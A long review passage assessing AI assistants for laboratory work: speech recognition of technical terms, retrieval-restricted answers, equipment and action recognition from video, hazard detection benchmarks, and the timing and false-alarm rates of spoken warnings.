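Some of the clearest measurements of how well speech recognition handles technical words come from VISION, an assistant that lets scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State control an X-ray instrument by voice. Technical vocabulary poses the same problem in wet labs. In *VISION*, Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024) started with Whisper, an OpenAI model that gets about 9.3% of words wrong on a standard collection of English speech. Whisper struggled with terms such as SAXS (small-angle X-ray scattering).

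The team taught Whisper the new words without recording anyone. They put each term into about 50 sentence templates, had a computer read the sentences aloud, and trained the model on the audio. Errors dropped sharply after about 30 examples and almost disappeared after 40. Training on one term took about 40 seconds. Training on seven terms at once took about four minutes, and the model then made no errors on the test sentences for those terms.

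A wet lab could do the same with its list of reagents. At the same rate, 200 names would take about two hours. But some reagent names are hard to tell apart, such as EDTA and EGTA, two chemicals that bind different metals to different degrees. The VISION test sentences also came from templates, apparently in synthetic speech, which varies less than real voices. The tests covered vocabulary, so they are a poor guide to performance with spoken numbers, unfamiliar accents or centrifuge noise.

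Word error rates also count every word equally. Suppose a scientist says, "Add fifteen microlitres of buffer B to tube three." If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it gets one word in nine wrong, an error rate of 11%. If it transcribes "of" as "off" instead, the error rate is the same, but the intended instruction is still clear. A laboratory choosing a speech system should therefore count errors in numbers, units and names separately, since a system with more errors overall could still be safer.

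Even a perfect transcript can lead to a wrong instruction. VISION passes the transcript to a language model, which turns it into computer code for the instrument. The team used Qwen2.5-Coder, which produced the right code for 77.5% of 120 short commands. That score is probably inflated, because the team refined its instructions to the model using the same commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 83%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones should do better.

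VISION displays the code and waits for the user to confirm or edit it before anything runs. According to *VISION*, a summary on Brookhaven National Laboratory's website, the code takes a few seconds to produce, so the check needn't take long. The check protects a scientist who can read the code, but a beginner could confirm a wrong command as easily as a right one, because she would mainly be confirming that code had appeared on the screen.

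Even when the software transcribes speech correctly, the user may be mistaken or leave out something essential. For instance, a protocol may call for an enzyme that loosens human cells from their dish so they can be moved to a new one. A beginner who sees the cells floating might report that they have died, and an assistant that accepts this might tell her to throw away a healthy culture. If she says "I spun it at three thousand" without a unit, an assistant that assumes "rpm" may miss the mistake that explains her result. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that requests, especially from new users, can be ambiguous or incomplete, and they were still working on ways for VISION to ask for the missing information.

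### Remedies and their limits

An obvious way to prevent guesses is to make the assistant answer only from the laboratory's approved protocol. Developers usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a chosen set of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question.

*Bridging the Experimental Last Mile* (Miura, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps people use powder X-ray diffraction, a method that identifies materials from the way they scatter X-rays. Students recorded the procedure from their own viewpoint, and a multimodal model turned the videos into a manual. The manual includes details that ordinary instructions could omit, such as physical techniques and sounds that confirm a step. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) restricts the assistant's answers to this manual, and strict standing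 instructions to the model provide a second safeguard.

Instructors found that the assistant's answers matched the guidance they expected when the manual covered the question, and that it appropriately refused questions the manual didn't cover. Experts gave its advisory reports 4.00 out of 4 for safety and 3.25 for usefulness. The perfect safety score is encouraging, but this was a proof of concept on one technique, so the score doesn't show that the assistant would be safe elsewhere.

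Both layers can fail. RAG can retrieve an old version of the protocol or a passage about a different instrument, and the model may not obey its standing instructions. The manual comes from recordings of students, so someone competent has to check it before others rely on it. Otherwise, one student's bad habit could become the approved method. Restricting the assistant to the approved protocol also would not settle what "1:10" means if the protocol leaves it unclear.

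A clear refusal is better than an invented answer, but questions that the manual covers only in part are harder. For example, it might give the centrifuge setting for one rotor when the user has another. The assistant should then give the part of the answer it can support and identify what is missing. The user also needs a person to ask. Many laboratory workers already use their own AI accounts, so a beginner who gets a refusal halfway through a timed step may put the same question to a chatbot with no restrictions.

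*Advancing Lab Based Guidance Using an AI Driven Virtual Assistant* (Maher, 2026) describes an assistant for students at Imperial College London that answers only from material approved by the module leader. To reduce errors in the student's description, it also reads her measurements, plots and current task directly from the laboratory software, and rephrases her question before passing it to the model. Reading the measurements directly means that she doesn't have to describe them correctly. Rephrasing is riskier, because the software could turn an unusual but accurate question into a common one.

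Clarifying questions can resolve many ambiguities before they cause harm. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* can ask up to ten, each with several suggested answers and space for another. The assistant should ask a beginner about something she can see. She probably doesn't know her rotor's radius, but she can read its model number, and the software can look up the radius. The assistant should also save its questions for cases where the answer matters, particularly since several of the scientists Hou interviewed disliked interruptions. For example, it should ask what "1:2" means but needn't ask about "1:1,000".

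Having the assistant read quantities back works well against mishearing, because the user knows what she said. "One five microlitres" is harder to mishear than "fifteen", and showing the number on a display means she can't mishear the reply. Reading back helps much less when the number came from the assistant. The user can repeat "3,000 rpm" perfectly and still be wrong, unless she checks the written protocol and sees that the unit is × g. A good display would therefore show the original line of the protocol next to the assistant's version.

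Automatic validation relies on fixed rules instead of the user's judgement. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, software checks that devices exist and that values have suitable units and fall within permitted ranges. With these checks and the model's own corrections, the agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%), all in a simulated colour-mixing laboratory. The plan that left out the beaker was one of the failures, so validation evidently didn't catch every missing step. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes further limits that software can enforce in a simulation before a run, including container capacities, maximum mixing speeds and forbidden chemical combinations.

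An assistant for a human worker could use similar rules. These rules would easily catch an instruction to put 5 mL into a 1.5 mL tube. They would not catch 3,000 rpm in place of 3,000 × g from the number alone, because both are ordinary settings. To catch that error, the software would have to store the unit with the number and do the conversion. The rules would also miss a wrong reading of "1:10", because 9 mL and 10 mL are equally acceptable volumes. Whoever maintains the protocol can prevent this misreading by writing "add 1 mL of sample to 9 mL of buffer", which takes a few seconds and also helps human readers.

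Validation before the work starts also can't establish what state the equipment will be in when the user reaches it. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that correct code can still lead to an unsafe handover to a person, unless the system waits for hot equipment to cool and checks its temperature. An automated laboratory can often get the equipment's state from the device, but at an ordinary bench the assistant usually has to rely on the camera or the user.

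## Why does an assistant confuse equipment or misjudge what it sees?

While designing their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues noticed that a multimodal version of ChatGPT frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They called this the "red-button problem". Instructions for specific equipment were a common weak point.

The team doesn't report how often this happened, so the observation can't provide an error rate, least of all for a newer model. It does suggest that an assistant can be wrong about equipment without misreading anything, by describing equipment that isn't there.

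### A typical panel in place of the real one

The model probably described a typical control panel because it couldn't make out the real one, though this is an inference that Romero-Severson and colleagues didn't test. A vision-language model's answer depends on the picture and on patterns from its training, and many machines have a red button for stopping or switching off. A clear picture should outweigh those patterns, but some volunteers had trouble pointing the camera at their work, so the picture was probably often poor.

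Suppose that 70% of similar machines have a red button. If a blurred picture is only twice as likely to come from a machine without one, the probability that this machine has a red button is still

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 2} \approx 0.54$$

If a sharp picture is 50 times as likely to come from a machine without a red button, the probability that the machine has one falls to about 4%. With the blurred picture, the red button remains the best guess, and the assistant may present that guess as an instruction. A model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why a bad camera angle can produce a confident mistake.

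The problem seemed to go away with o1, which had no live picture of the equipment, so better vision can't be the reason. Volunteers may have avoided the problem by using ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which the team encouraged and which could have found the manufacturer's manual on the web. If so, a typed model number may sometimes give an assistant more reliable information about the equipment than live video does.

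Goto and Hasebe (2026), in *CREOLab*, tested a closely related idea by filming 13 short tasks in which someone uses a tool in an unusual way, such as rolling weighing paper into a funnel. They filmed each task five times with the same actions, first with no irrelevant objects and then adding one kind at a time, up to four. They then had several models describe the steps, focusing on GPT-5. A model that based its description on the hand movements would describe all five versions the same way.

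GPT-5's descriptions got worse when there were more kinds of object on the bench. Each description started with 100 points and lost 15 for leaving out an essential step or 8 for adding an unnecessary one. On the ten tasks in the final test, scores fell by about 3.5 points for each extra kind of object when GPT-5 received a correct list of the objects, and by 2.1 points when it had to identify them itself. Four extra kinds would therefore lower a score by up to 14 points, about as much as leaving out one essential step.

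In one task, a person puts a crystal in a dish and covers it with filter paper. GPT-5 left out the covering step even with no irrelevant objects on the bench. When Goto and Hasebe added ethanol, a powder and a beaker to the bench, GPT-5 reported stirring that never took place. When they added a laboratory balance, it reported steps for using the balance.

The size of the effect varied a lot between tasks, and GPT-5 graded its own descriptions. Goto and Hasebe also chose tasks in which a tool's usual purpose is misleading, whereas in a routine procedure the objects are normally a good clue to the action. But beginners' mistakes also involve using ordinary objects in unusual ways. If a beginner puts a pipette into the wrong bottle, a model that relies too much on the objects may describe the correct step, and she would take that as confirmation that she had done it correctly.

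### From naming an instrument to following a procedure

Recognising laboratory equipment involves several tasks of very different difficulty. The table lists six, roughly from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement, because no published test appears to score the same models on all six.

| Task | What makes it hard | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an instrument | Little, if the picture is clear | Calling a heating block a water bath |
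| Telling similar models apart | They may differ only in a badge or a few keys | Giving instructions for another panel |
| Reading a display or scale | Glare, viewing angle, missing units | Reading 10 µL as 100 µL |
| Reading a tube label | Small, curved, often handwritten | Taking tube 7 for tube 1 |
| Locating a well on a plate | Dozens of identical wells | Recording B4 instead of B3 |
| Following an action over time | Hidden hands, similar steps, gaps between frames | Reporting a step that nobody did |

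MaCBench, a 2025 benchmark by Alampara and colleagues, tests multimodal models on chemistry and materials science. Li and colleagues describe it as a set of multiple-choice and numerical questions about figures and laboratory photographs. The leading models of the time identified equipment almost perfectly but struggled with spatial reasoning.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a beginner usually knows that she is standing at a centrifuge but needs to know how this particular one works. Skowronek and colleagues' proteomics agent likewise did much better with common equipment than with look-alikes or individual wells.

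Interpreting a reading also depends on identifying the equipment. On one widely used range of micropipettes, the volume display has three digits and no unit. "100" means 10 µL on a 20 µL pipette, 100 µL on a 200 µL pipette and 1,000 µL on a 1,000 µL pipette. An assistant could read all three digits correctly and still be wrong by a factor of ten if it mistook a 20 µL pipette for a 200 µL one. The model number is on the pipette, but the user's hand often covers it.

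Assistants misread labels mostly because the image resolution is too low. Suppose a camera's picture is 3,840 pixels wide and shows 60 cm of bench. A handwritten letter 3 mm high is then about 19 pixels tall, which is enough to read. If software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide to save time, the letter is about 3 pixels tall, and no model can reliably read it. Holding the tube close to the camera solves the problem, but the user has no way of knowing that she needs to, because the label looks clear to her.

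A model might see every well on a plate clearly and still name the wrong one. A standard plate has 96 wells in eight lettered rows and twelve numbered columns. If the plate is rotated 180 degrees and the model misses this, it will record B3 as G10 and mislabel every other well in the same way. The error is hard to spot later because the record is internally consistent. The assistant should therefore find the printed letters or the notched corner before it counts wells.

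### Recognising actions

In *Activity recognition in scientific experimentation using multimodal visual encoding*, Gabrieli, Espejo Morales and colleagues (2024) recorded 60 people doing laboratory tasks, using cameras built into the participants' protective eyewear. They cut the recordings into four-second clips and tested how well several models recognised seven chemistry actions, such as adding a liquid, stirring and weighing a powder. They scored the models using F1, as Scholl and colleagues did for their wrist sensor.

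Two general models with no laboratory training scored 0.03 and 0.12, below the 0.22 expected from guessing at random in proportion to how common each action was. Training on the laboratory clips made a large difference, and the best video-only system reached 0.57. For another system, the team drew a dot on each frame to mark where the person was looking, which raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, the highest in the study. Eye-tracking glasses could supply the same information, which might be particularly helpful on a crowded bench.

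The team also scored how well each system reconstructed the order of actions in a whole procedure. The best result was 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for random guessing. In a procedure with eight actions, 0.75 means someone would have to add, delete or change about two of them to correct the record. That might be acceptable in a draft for a scientist to edit, but a beginner couldn't rely on it to tell which step she was on.

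A separate test used three ways of treating a computer chip with liquid, which involve the same objects and differ only in how the hand moves. The best system scored 0.56, while a similar one that generated its answers with a language model scored 0.41. In the chemistry clips, that language-based system was best at recognising measurements with an instrument. Gabrieli and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the distinctive colour and position of the pH meter. Their explanation fits the evidence from Goto and Hasebe that models rely more on objects than on movement.

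*From Instructions to Assistance* (2026) reports a similar result for assembly work. Two open models were given video frames and two pages of an instruction manual, and had to name the current step. They were right 24% and 20% of the time. The pages contained about four steps on average, so picking one at random would have been right about 25% of the time.

Both studies used fairly small models that are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current commercial models can do. They still show that a model can describe a scene fluently but do no better than chance at identifying where it belongs in a procedure. Tests of APEX showed that the history of earlier steps helps.

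### What a camera can't show

For safety, Goto and Hasebe filmed water in place of alcohol and kitchen seasonings in place of reagents, because these look much the same on video. This was sensible for their purpose, but it also illustrates a limit that better models won't remove, because a picture of a clear liquid doesn't contain the information needed to identify it. An assistant has to guess unless it can read the label or follow the liquid from a labelled bottle without losing sight of it.

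An assistant can also misjudge a sample's temperature if it relies on a camera's view of the heating block's display, which shows the temperature of the block. A tube that has just come off ice takes time to warm up, so a short step can end before the sample has spent the intended time at the intended temperature.

A camera can record some breaches of sterile technique, such as a sleeve passing over an open dish, but it can't show whether bacteria landed in the dish. If the assistant reports no breach, it may have missed one, or the dish may have been contaminated before the recording started.

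Force is also mostly invisible. Video might show someone pressing a pipette's plunger, but not the resistance she uses to judge whether she has reached the first stop or gone past it. If she goes past it before drawing up liquid, she will draw up too much. A slightly loose cap can look the same as a tight one until the liquid evaporates.

Other sensors can fill some of these gaps. A probe can measure the sample's temperature, and a balance connected to the assistant can send it the weight directly. Goto and Hasebe mention an earlier dataset whose makers attached QR codes to laboratory items so that software could identify them without relying on their appearance. This would help with clear liquids, as long as each bottle contains the liquid that its code identifies.

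Sterility needs a different kind of check. A common one is to incubate some of the growth medium without adding cells. If something grows, the medium was contaminated. The result takes a day or more, but it is much better evidence than an assistant's statement that the technique looked clean.

### LabSuperVision

The most relevant test of video understanding in wet labs is LabSuperVision, which Cong and colleagues made from their own recordings of more than 200 laboratory sessions. They asked four models to write out the procedure from a video (protocol alignment) and to list what the person did wrong (error identification). Five experts scored the answers from 0 to 5.

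Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at protocol alignment, scoring 2.86, though the team's data tables give 2.40 for unclear reasons. A score of 3 means that an answer captures the general workflow but misses some key steps or gets them slightly wrong. The test is hard, and in one respect probably harder than most bench work, because video rarely shows whether a pipette delivered 5 µL or 7 µL, while an assistant that already has the protocol doesn't need to work out the volume.

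At error identification, leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2. The scoring rules make this result worse than it looks. If a video contained no errors and the model reported none, the answer earned 5. If the video contained errors and the model found none of them, it earned 0. The team describes the collection as half videos with errors and half without. On such a set, a program that always answered "no errors" would average

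$$\frac{5 + 0}{2} = 2.5$$

which is higher than the leading models scored. It also follows that these models must have reported errors in some of the videos that had none, because otherwise they would have averaged at least 2.5 too. So the general models of 2025 both missed real mistakes and invented others, and a beginner using one would have had trouble knowing when to listen to it.

The scores also depended on the grader. GPT-5 marked the same answers by the same rules and gave GPT-4o a score of 1.06, about half of what the human experts gave it. Differences of a few tenths of a point between models therefore don't mean much.

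### Does the 90% claim hold up?

Cong and colleagues report that the largest version of their own model, trained on laboratory video, detects errors with more than 90% accuracy and beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure they used. Training on suitable video probably helped a great deal, as it did in the IBM team's study. It is much less certain that the model would be as accurate in another laboratory.

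The same team recorded the videos, labelled the errors, trained the model and ran the test. This is normal for a new system and doesn't imply wrongdoing, but people who develop and test a system in the same place tend to make many small choices that suit it. No outside group appears to have repeated the test.

The 90% accuracy figure also comes from an easier task than the scores out of 5. The team counts an answer as right if the model correctly decides whether a short clip follows the protocol, even if it doesn't identify any mistake. The two results therefore don't show that training raised performance from 2 out of 5 to 90%.

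One task in the public version of LabSuperVision uses 246 short clips of people handling pipettes. The model chooses between "correct" and several kinds of mistake, such as reusing a tip or touching a surface with it. For the published score, the software counts every kind of mistake as "error", so a model gets full credit for reporting a reused tip when the actual mistake was touching the bench with it. Either warning might lead a beginner to change the tip, but only the correct one would teach her to keep it off the bench.

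It is also unclear how much the test videos differed from the training videos. The paper describes splitting all three video collections between training and testing, which would put some of the team's own recordings in the training set. Elsewhere the team describes training on the two outside collections and testing on its own clips, and separating its recordings by room and person. The second arrangement would be a much stronger test.

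If the first description is right, how the team split the clips matters a lot, because they filmed some procedures from more than one angle at once. A random split could put one view of a procedure in the training set and another in the test set, so the model would be tested on a performance it had, in effect, already been trained on. Splitting the recordings by person and room avoids this.

The team describes a test set of 2,000 clips. If the clips were independent, they would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 1.3 percentage points. But clips from one recording share the same hands, bench and lighting, so 2,000 clips from a few dozen recordings give a much less precise estimate than 2,000 clips from different people.

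The kinds of error also matter. Of the team's released action-camera videos, 66 have a matching protocol, and 16 of those contain a labelled error. In 14 of the 16, someone left something out or failed to change a pipette tip. None involves a wrong volume or machine setting. If the test clips were similar, the 90% applies mostly to omissions and unchanged pipette tips. Omissions were also by far the easiest errors for Skowronek and colleagues' agent to find.

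An assistant's performance could fall sharply in an unfamiliar laboratory, where the pipettes, labels, lighting and habits would be different. When Scholl and colleagues tested their wrist sensor on a new person, its score fell by more than half. Their system was much simpler and used a different kind of sensor, so the result is only a warning about how much tests on familiar data can overstate performance.

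A laboratory could check this itself in an afternoon. Staff could film 40 short clips of their own routine work, 20 of them with a deliberate mistake, and count how many the system judged correctly. If its accuracy there were really 90%, it would get about 36 right, and it would get fewer than 32 right less than 2% of the time. A result of 28 would be strong evidence that the published figure didn't carry over. (Even a good result would come from a test where half of the clips contain errors, and in ordinary work most don't.)

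### What is known about 2026 models

As of October 2026, there don't appear to be any published results for this year's leading models on laboratory video. The closest evidence comes from still images. Li and colleagues tested eight models on LabOPBench, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score at 45.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.9%.

People also score low on these questions. Li and colleagues gave 100 of the organic chemistry questions to five undergraduates, who averaged 31.0%, and five participants at PhD level, who averaged 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. The human averages are uncertain because each group had only five people, but the best models seem to be close to trained chemists on this test and well ahead of undergraduates. A beginner might therefore reasonably want a second opinion on a photograph from one of these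 models.

Li and colleagues examined the imperfect answers of the three best models and found that misread evidence was the most common error, at 40.0%. Another 35.8% of the errors were explanations or recommendations that conflicted with the state of the experiment. In one example, a model was given an image of a thin-layer chromatography plate, which chemists use to separate a mixture into spots. The solvent was unsuitable, but the model attributed the bad result to how the chemist had applied the sample, which was normal. A beginner who followed the model's advice would repeat the test with less sample and get the same bad result.

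Poor resolution is unlikely to explain most of these errors, because Li and colleagues told their question writers to avoid evidence that depended on hard-to-see details. Small labels and crowded plates could therefore cause further mistakes that this test doesn't measure.

The team also replaced the images with ones that didn't match the questions. The average score of the eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the pictures mattered. But the models still earned about half their usual marks, presumably from the written description and general knowledge of chemistry. A sensible answer about a photograph is therefore weak evidence that the model used the photograph. Before trusting what the assistant says about the buttons, a user can ask it to read out something it couldn't have guessed, such as the serial number on the panel.

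## Can an assistant recognise a hazard and warn in time?

Suppose a newcomer tears her glove while moving bacteria onto growth plates. To protect her, an assistant has to recall that a torn glove needs replacing at once, detect the tear, and warn her before the bacteria reach her skin. Models are fairly good at recalling safety rules but much less reliable at detecting when someone is breaking one, and they have so far been poor at giving warnings at the right moment.

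### Knowing the rules

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in January 2026, but the models date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones may well score higher. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with a picture, and 404 written scenarios, one of which is about the torn glove. GPT-4o did best on the multiple-choice questions, correctly answering about 87% of the text questions and 85% of the picture questions.

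Fifty volunteers, mostly graduate students, scored lower than GPT-4o. Each answered 25 of the questions, and they got 65.5% right on average, with a best score of 83%. But they had to answer from memory, whereas someone in a laboratory can look a rule up or ask a colleague. Zhou and colleagues expect that experts with access to references would get nearly everything right. GPT-4o therefore seems to recall more rules than a typical student, but that doesn't make it a safer guide than the laboratory's own manual.

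The scenarios were harder. In one of the two tasks based on them, the model had to list what could go wrong and was scored on the share of reference answers it mentioned. No model reached 70% overall. The models averaged 70.3% on common hazards but only 52.9% on improper operation, such as failing to replace the torn glove. This is a problem for a beginner, who probably knows that bacteria can infect her and needs to hear what she is doing wrong.

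This task also didn't penalise models for listing too many hazards. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 67.9%, partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, it scored below GPT-4o and o3-mini. Long lists are less useful in a laboratory, where somebody holding a flask can't act on ten warnings at once.

The most common mistake was getting priorities wrong. In a scenario where students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, GPT-4o kept returning to the risk of fire and left out burns and the harm from breathing the vapour. Some of the other answers marked wrong are debatable, though. One question asks why chemists should avoid distilling a solvent to dryness. GPT-4o chose the formation of explosive compounds, while the official answer is that residues might decompose into hazardous byproducts. Many chemists would agree with GPT-4o, since explosive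 peroxides are a classic reason for the rule. The questions may also favour GPT-4o, because Zhou and colleagues used it to draft many of them. Most models did about as well on questions taken from university safety courses, so this bias is probably small.

*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* found that models which excelled at questions about materials science did poorly in laboratory settings. For hazards, one reason for this gap is that a written scenario states that a glove has torn, while at the bench the model has to detect the tear itself.

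### Seeing the hazard

In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate seeing from reasoning. Photographing real dangers would have meant staging them, so the team generated pictures from the LabSafety Bench scenarios. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a scene graph, which lists the important objects, their condition and how they relate (an open bottle near a hot plate, for example). An image generator then drew a picture from each list. People checked the lists, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture matched its list. The team kept 1,207 pictures, of which 37.4% contained an actual hazard, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

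Seven models then classified each scene as hazardous or not. The table gives the F1 scores of the five that did best with the picture alone. The written description in this version lists objects and conditions without labelling anything as dangerous.

| Model | Picture alone | Description alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
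| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

A program that called every scene hazardous would catch every hazard and be right 37.4% of the time, which gives it an F1 score of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.374 \times 1}{0.374 + 1} \approx 0.54$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only slightly better than an alarm that is always on when it had the picture alone, but it was right almost every time when it had the description. The models could evidently apply safety knowledge to a scene described in words, but they often failed to extract the relevant facts from the picture.

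The description includes only the objects that matter, so a model doesn't have to pick out an uncapped bottle from a crowded bench. Some of the gap may come from this advantage, or from pictures that didn't quite match the list. But the gap is large for most of the models, and adding the picture to the description lowered all five scores in the table, so perception seems to be the main weakness.

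The Gemini models' good scores on pictures should be treated with more caution, because Gemini 3 Pro chose which pictures to keep. It would have tended to discard those in which it couldn't recognise the hazard. Chakraborty and colleagues show one such case, in which Gemini wrongly rejected a picture with torn gloves. People also checked a sample of the pictures, and their decisions matched Gemini's only 63.2% of the time. The test was therefore probably easier than real scenes, especially for Gemini.

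A beginner could try to help the model by describing her bench aloud, but she can only mention an open bottle if she has noticed it. Asking the model to write its own description of the scene before looking for hazards raised Claude's score from 0.62 to 0.70 but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Pro. Chakraborty and colleagues got a larger improvement by training three small models to describe the scene first and to attend to the relevant part of the picture. The best of these models improved from 0.35 to 0.81 on generated pictures.

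They also tested these models on 21 real photographs, 13 with a hazard and 8 without. Before training, each model found one of the 13 hazards. Afterwards, the best found seven and the other two found four each. None raised a false alarm on the eight safe photographs, but eight is too few to establish much. A system that wrongly flagged a quarter of safe scenes would still have a 10% chance ($0.75^8$) of raising no false alarms on eight.

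### Knowing which rule applies

Many hazards depend on what the person is doing. A tube must be open while someone fills it, but leaving it open afterwards risks contamination. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, built a system that identifies the current step before looking for problems. A video classifier labels each second of the recording with one of 77 kinds of step, and software matches the sequence to one of 12 experiments. The system then retrieves safety notes for the step, including required protective equipment and forbidden actions. It gives a vision-language model these notes, the video and a summary of the equipment in view.

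Xu and Zhao tested the system on 80 segments of molecular biology video. An expert listed the safety issues in each segment and gave the system full, half or no credit for each issue. The expert also judged any extra issues it reported, so false warnings lowered the score. The average score rose from 0.4352 when the model had only the video to 0.6430 with the full system. The number of segments with a missed or partly covered issue fell from 52 to 27.

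One 65-second segment illustrates the difference. Someone is pipetting DNA into small tubes, and the expert found five issues:

- The person pipetting has no safety goggles.
- A bystander has no lab coat or gloves.
- The tubes have no visible labels.
- The tubes stand open on the bench.
- Someone briefly uses a phone.

The full system found everything except the phone, so it would score 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The model given only the video found the missing goggles and the bystander's missing protection, and added a general warning about standing too close to the work. If the expert judged that warning wrong, the model would score 2 out of 6, or 0.33. Missing goggles are a problem in almost any laboratory video, but a model needs some information about the step to identify an unlabelled tube as a problem.

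The full system also had the summary of equipment, so the gain doesn't come from knowing the step alone. The scores seem to rest on one expert's judgement, and Xu and Zhao don't mention hiding from the expert which version produced each report. Even with the extra information, the system missed at least part of an issue in a third of the segments. The classifier identified the step correctly in 89.5% of its own test segments, and when it is wrong the system may retrieve the wrong rules. Identifying the step should be easier for an assistant that already has the user's protocol, since it has only one procedure to follow.

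Retrieving safety rules doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues gave models passages from general safety documents, several of the best models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse. They tentatively suggest that the passages, though accurate, distracted the models from details of the question. This is compatible with Xu and Zhao's result, because Xu and Zhao supplied notes written for a particular step, while Zhou and colleagues supplied the two passages a search ranked highest. A laboratory would therefore do better to attach a short safety note to each step than to upload its whole safety manual.

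Xu and Zhao designed their system to produce reports, and it analyses a segment only after the step has ended. In the example, the warning about open tubes could arrive more than a minute after someone opened them, which is soon enough for a review at the end of the day but too late to protect the sample.

### Speaking at the right moment

*EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) measured how well assistants choose when to speak. The test used 170 recorded sessions in which a human instructor talked someone through a physical task, mostly assembly, while a head-worn camera filmed it. Each system had the task steps in writing. A system got credit for a remark if it began between 2.5 seconds before the instructor spoke and 1.5 seconds after.

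Gemini Live and two versions of OpenAI's gpt-realtime spoke at only about 2% of the moments when the instructor did. These services mostly wait for the user to speak, and people working with their hands are usually silent. The low rate therefore has more to do with what triggers the services to speak than with what they can see.

Kim then trained an open model on similar recordings. The best version spoke at 28.5% of the moments when the instructor did, and 48.2% of its remarks came at one of those moments. This is a large improvement, but the model still missed most of them. The scoring is strict, since a useful remark at any other moment counts as a mistake. The sessions were recorded, so nobody could react to what the assistant said. None of them took place in a wet lab, where the right moments to speak may be easier or harder to find.

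A warning also has to end before the person acts. When the instructors gave a direction that led to an action, they finished speaking 1.7 seconds before the action on average. When Kim's two main versions began speaking at a good moment, they were still talking after the person had started the action in 24% and 28% of cases. For an older text-based assistant with a synthetic voice added, the figure was 62%.

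An eight-word sentence takes about three seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so a spoken warning should begin with "stop" and explain afterwards. A flash on the display could be faster still. But a system like LabOS probably has a delay of several seconds, longer than the 1.7-second margin, so even a one-word warning about a sudden hazard would usually come too late.

Head movement could help an assistant time its warnings. People tend to keep their heads still during careful work and move them when looking for the next item. *Pro²Assist* uses this and other cues, and reports up to 2.29 times the timing accuracy of other systems on everyday tasks. The pause between steps is a good time for a reminder about goggles, but if a glove tears during a step, the warning can't wait for the next pause.

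The simplest way for an assistant to miss fewer moments is to speak more often. One of Kim's variants did this and caught 37.1% of the instructor's moments instead of 28.5%, but the share of its remarks that were well timed fell from 48.2% to 40.1%. This drawback can be much greater for safety warnings, because real problems are rarer than occasions for advice.

### Why most warnings could be false

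Imagine a newcomer who follows ten protocols of 20 steps each and makes two mistakes in the 200 steps. Her assistant checks every step. Assume that it detects 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. On average it gives 1.8 correct warnings ($2 \times 0.9$) and 19.8 false ones ($198 \times 0.1$), so the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 19.8} \approx 8\%$$

She would hear about eleven false warnings for every correct one from a system that sounds 90% reliable.

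This problem is hard to see in test sets such as LabSuperVision, where about half of the videos contain errors. The table assumes a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate throughout, and varies the share of cases that involve a real problem.

| What the assistant checks | Share with a real problem | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues' real photographs | 62% | 94% |
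| A test set with errors in half of the videos | 50% | 90% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues' generated pictures | 37% | 84% |
| Steps by someone who gets 1 in 20 wrong | 5% | 32% |
| Steps by someone who gets 1 in 100 wrong | 1% | 8% |

The assistant is the same in every row, but its warnings are more useful to a clumsy beginner than to a careful one, and they become less useful as the beginner improves.

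If the assistant caught every mistake, the share of warnings that were correct in the last row would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Developers who want people to trust a warning should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms, and should report how many their system raises per hour of ordinary, correct work.

They could also have the system check twice and warn only if both checks agree. If the errors in the two checks were independent, detection would fall to 81% and false alarms to 1%, and 45% of warnings would be right. In practice the checks would often share the same mistake, because a label blurred in one frame is usually blurred in the next. *Pro²Assist* does something similar by comparing each judgement with its earlier ones. But a second check takes time, so the warning may come too late if, for example, a glove tears.

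Some false alarms come from treating an object as dangerous in itself. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 Pro as a checker, it marked scenes as hazardous because they included a biological waste container. Storing the waste badly would be a hazard, but a laboratory without such a container would be less safe. An assistant that made this mistake would warn the newcomer every time she faced the container.

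### Frequent warnings and misleading silence

It would be rational for the newcomer to check all of these warnings. If each check takes ten seconds, the 21.6 warnings over ten protocols take her less than four minutes and save her from nearly two mistakes, either of which could ruin a day's work. But after a run of false alarms, people respond more slowly or switch the device off, which is known as alarm fatigue. Hospitals have long had this problem with patient monitors.

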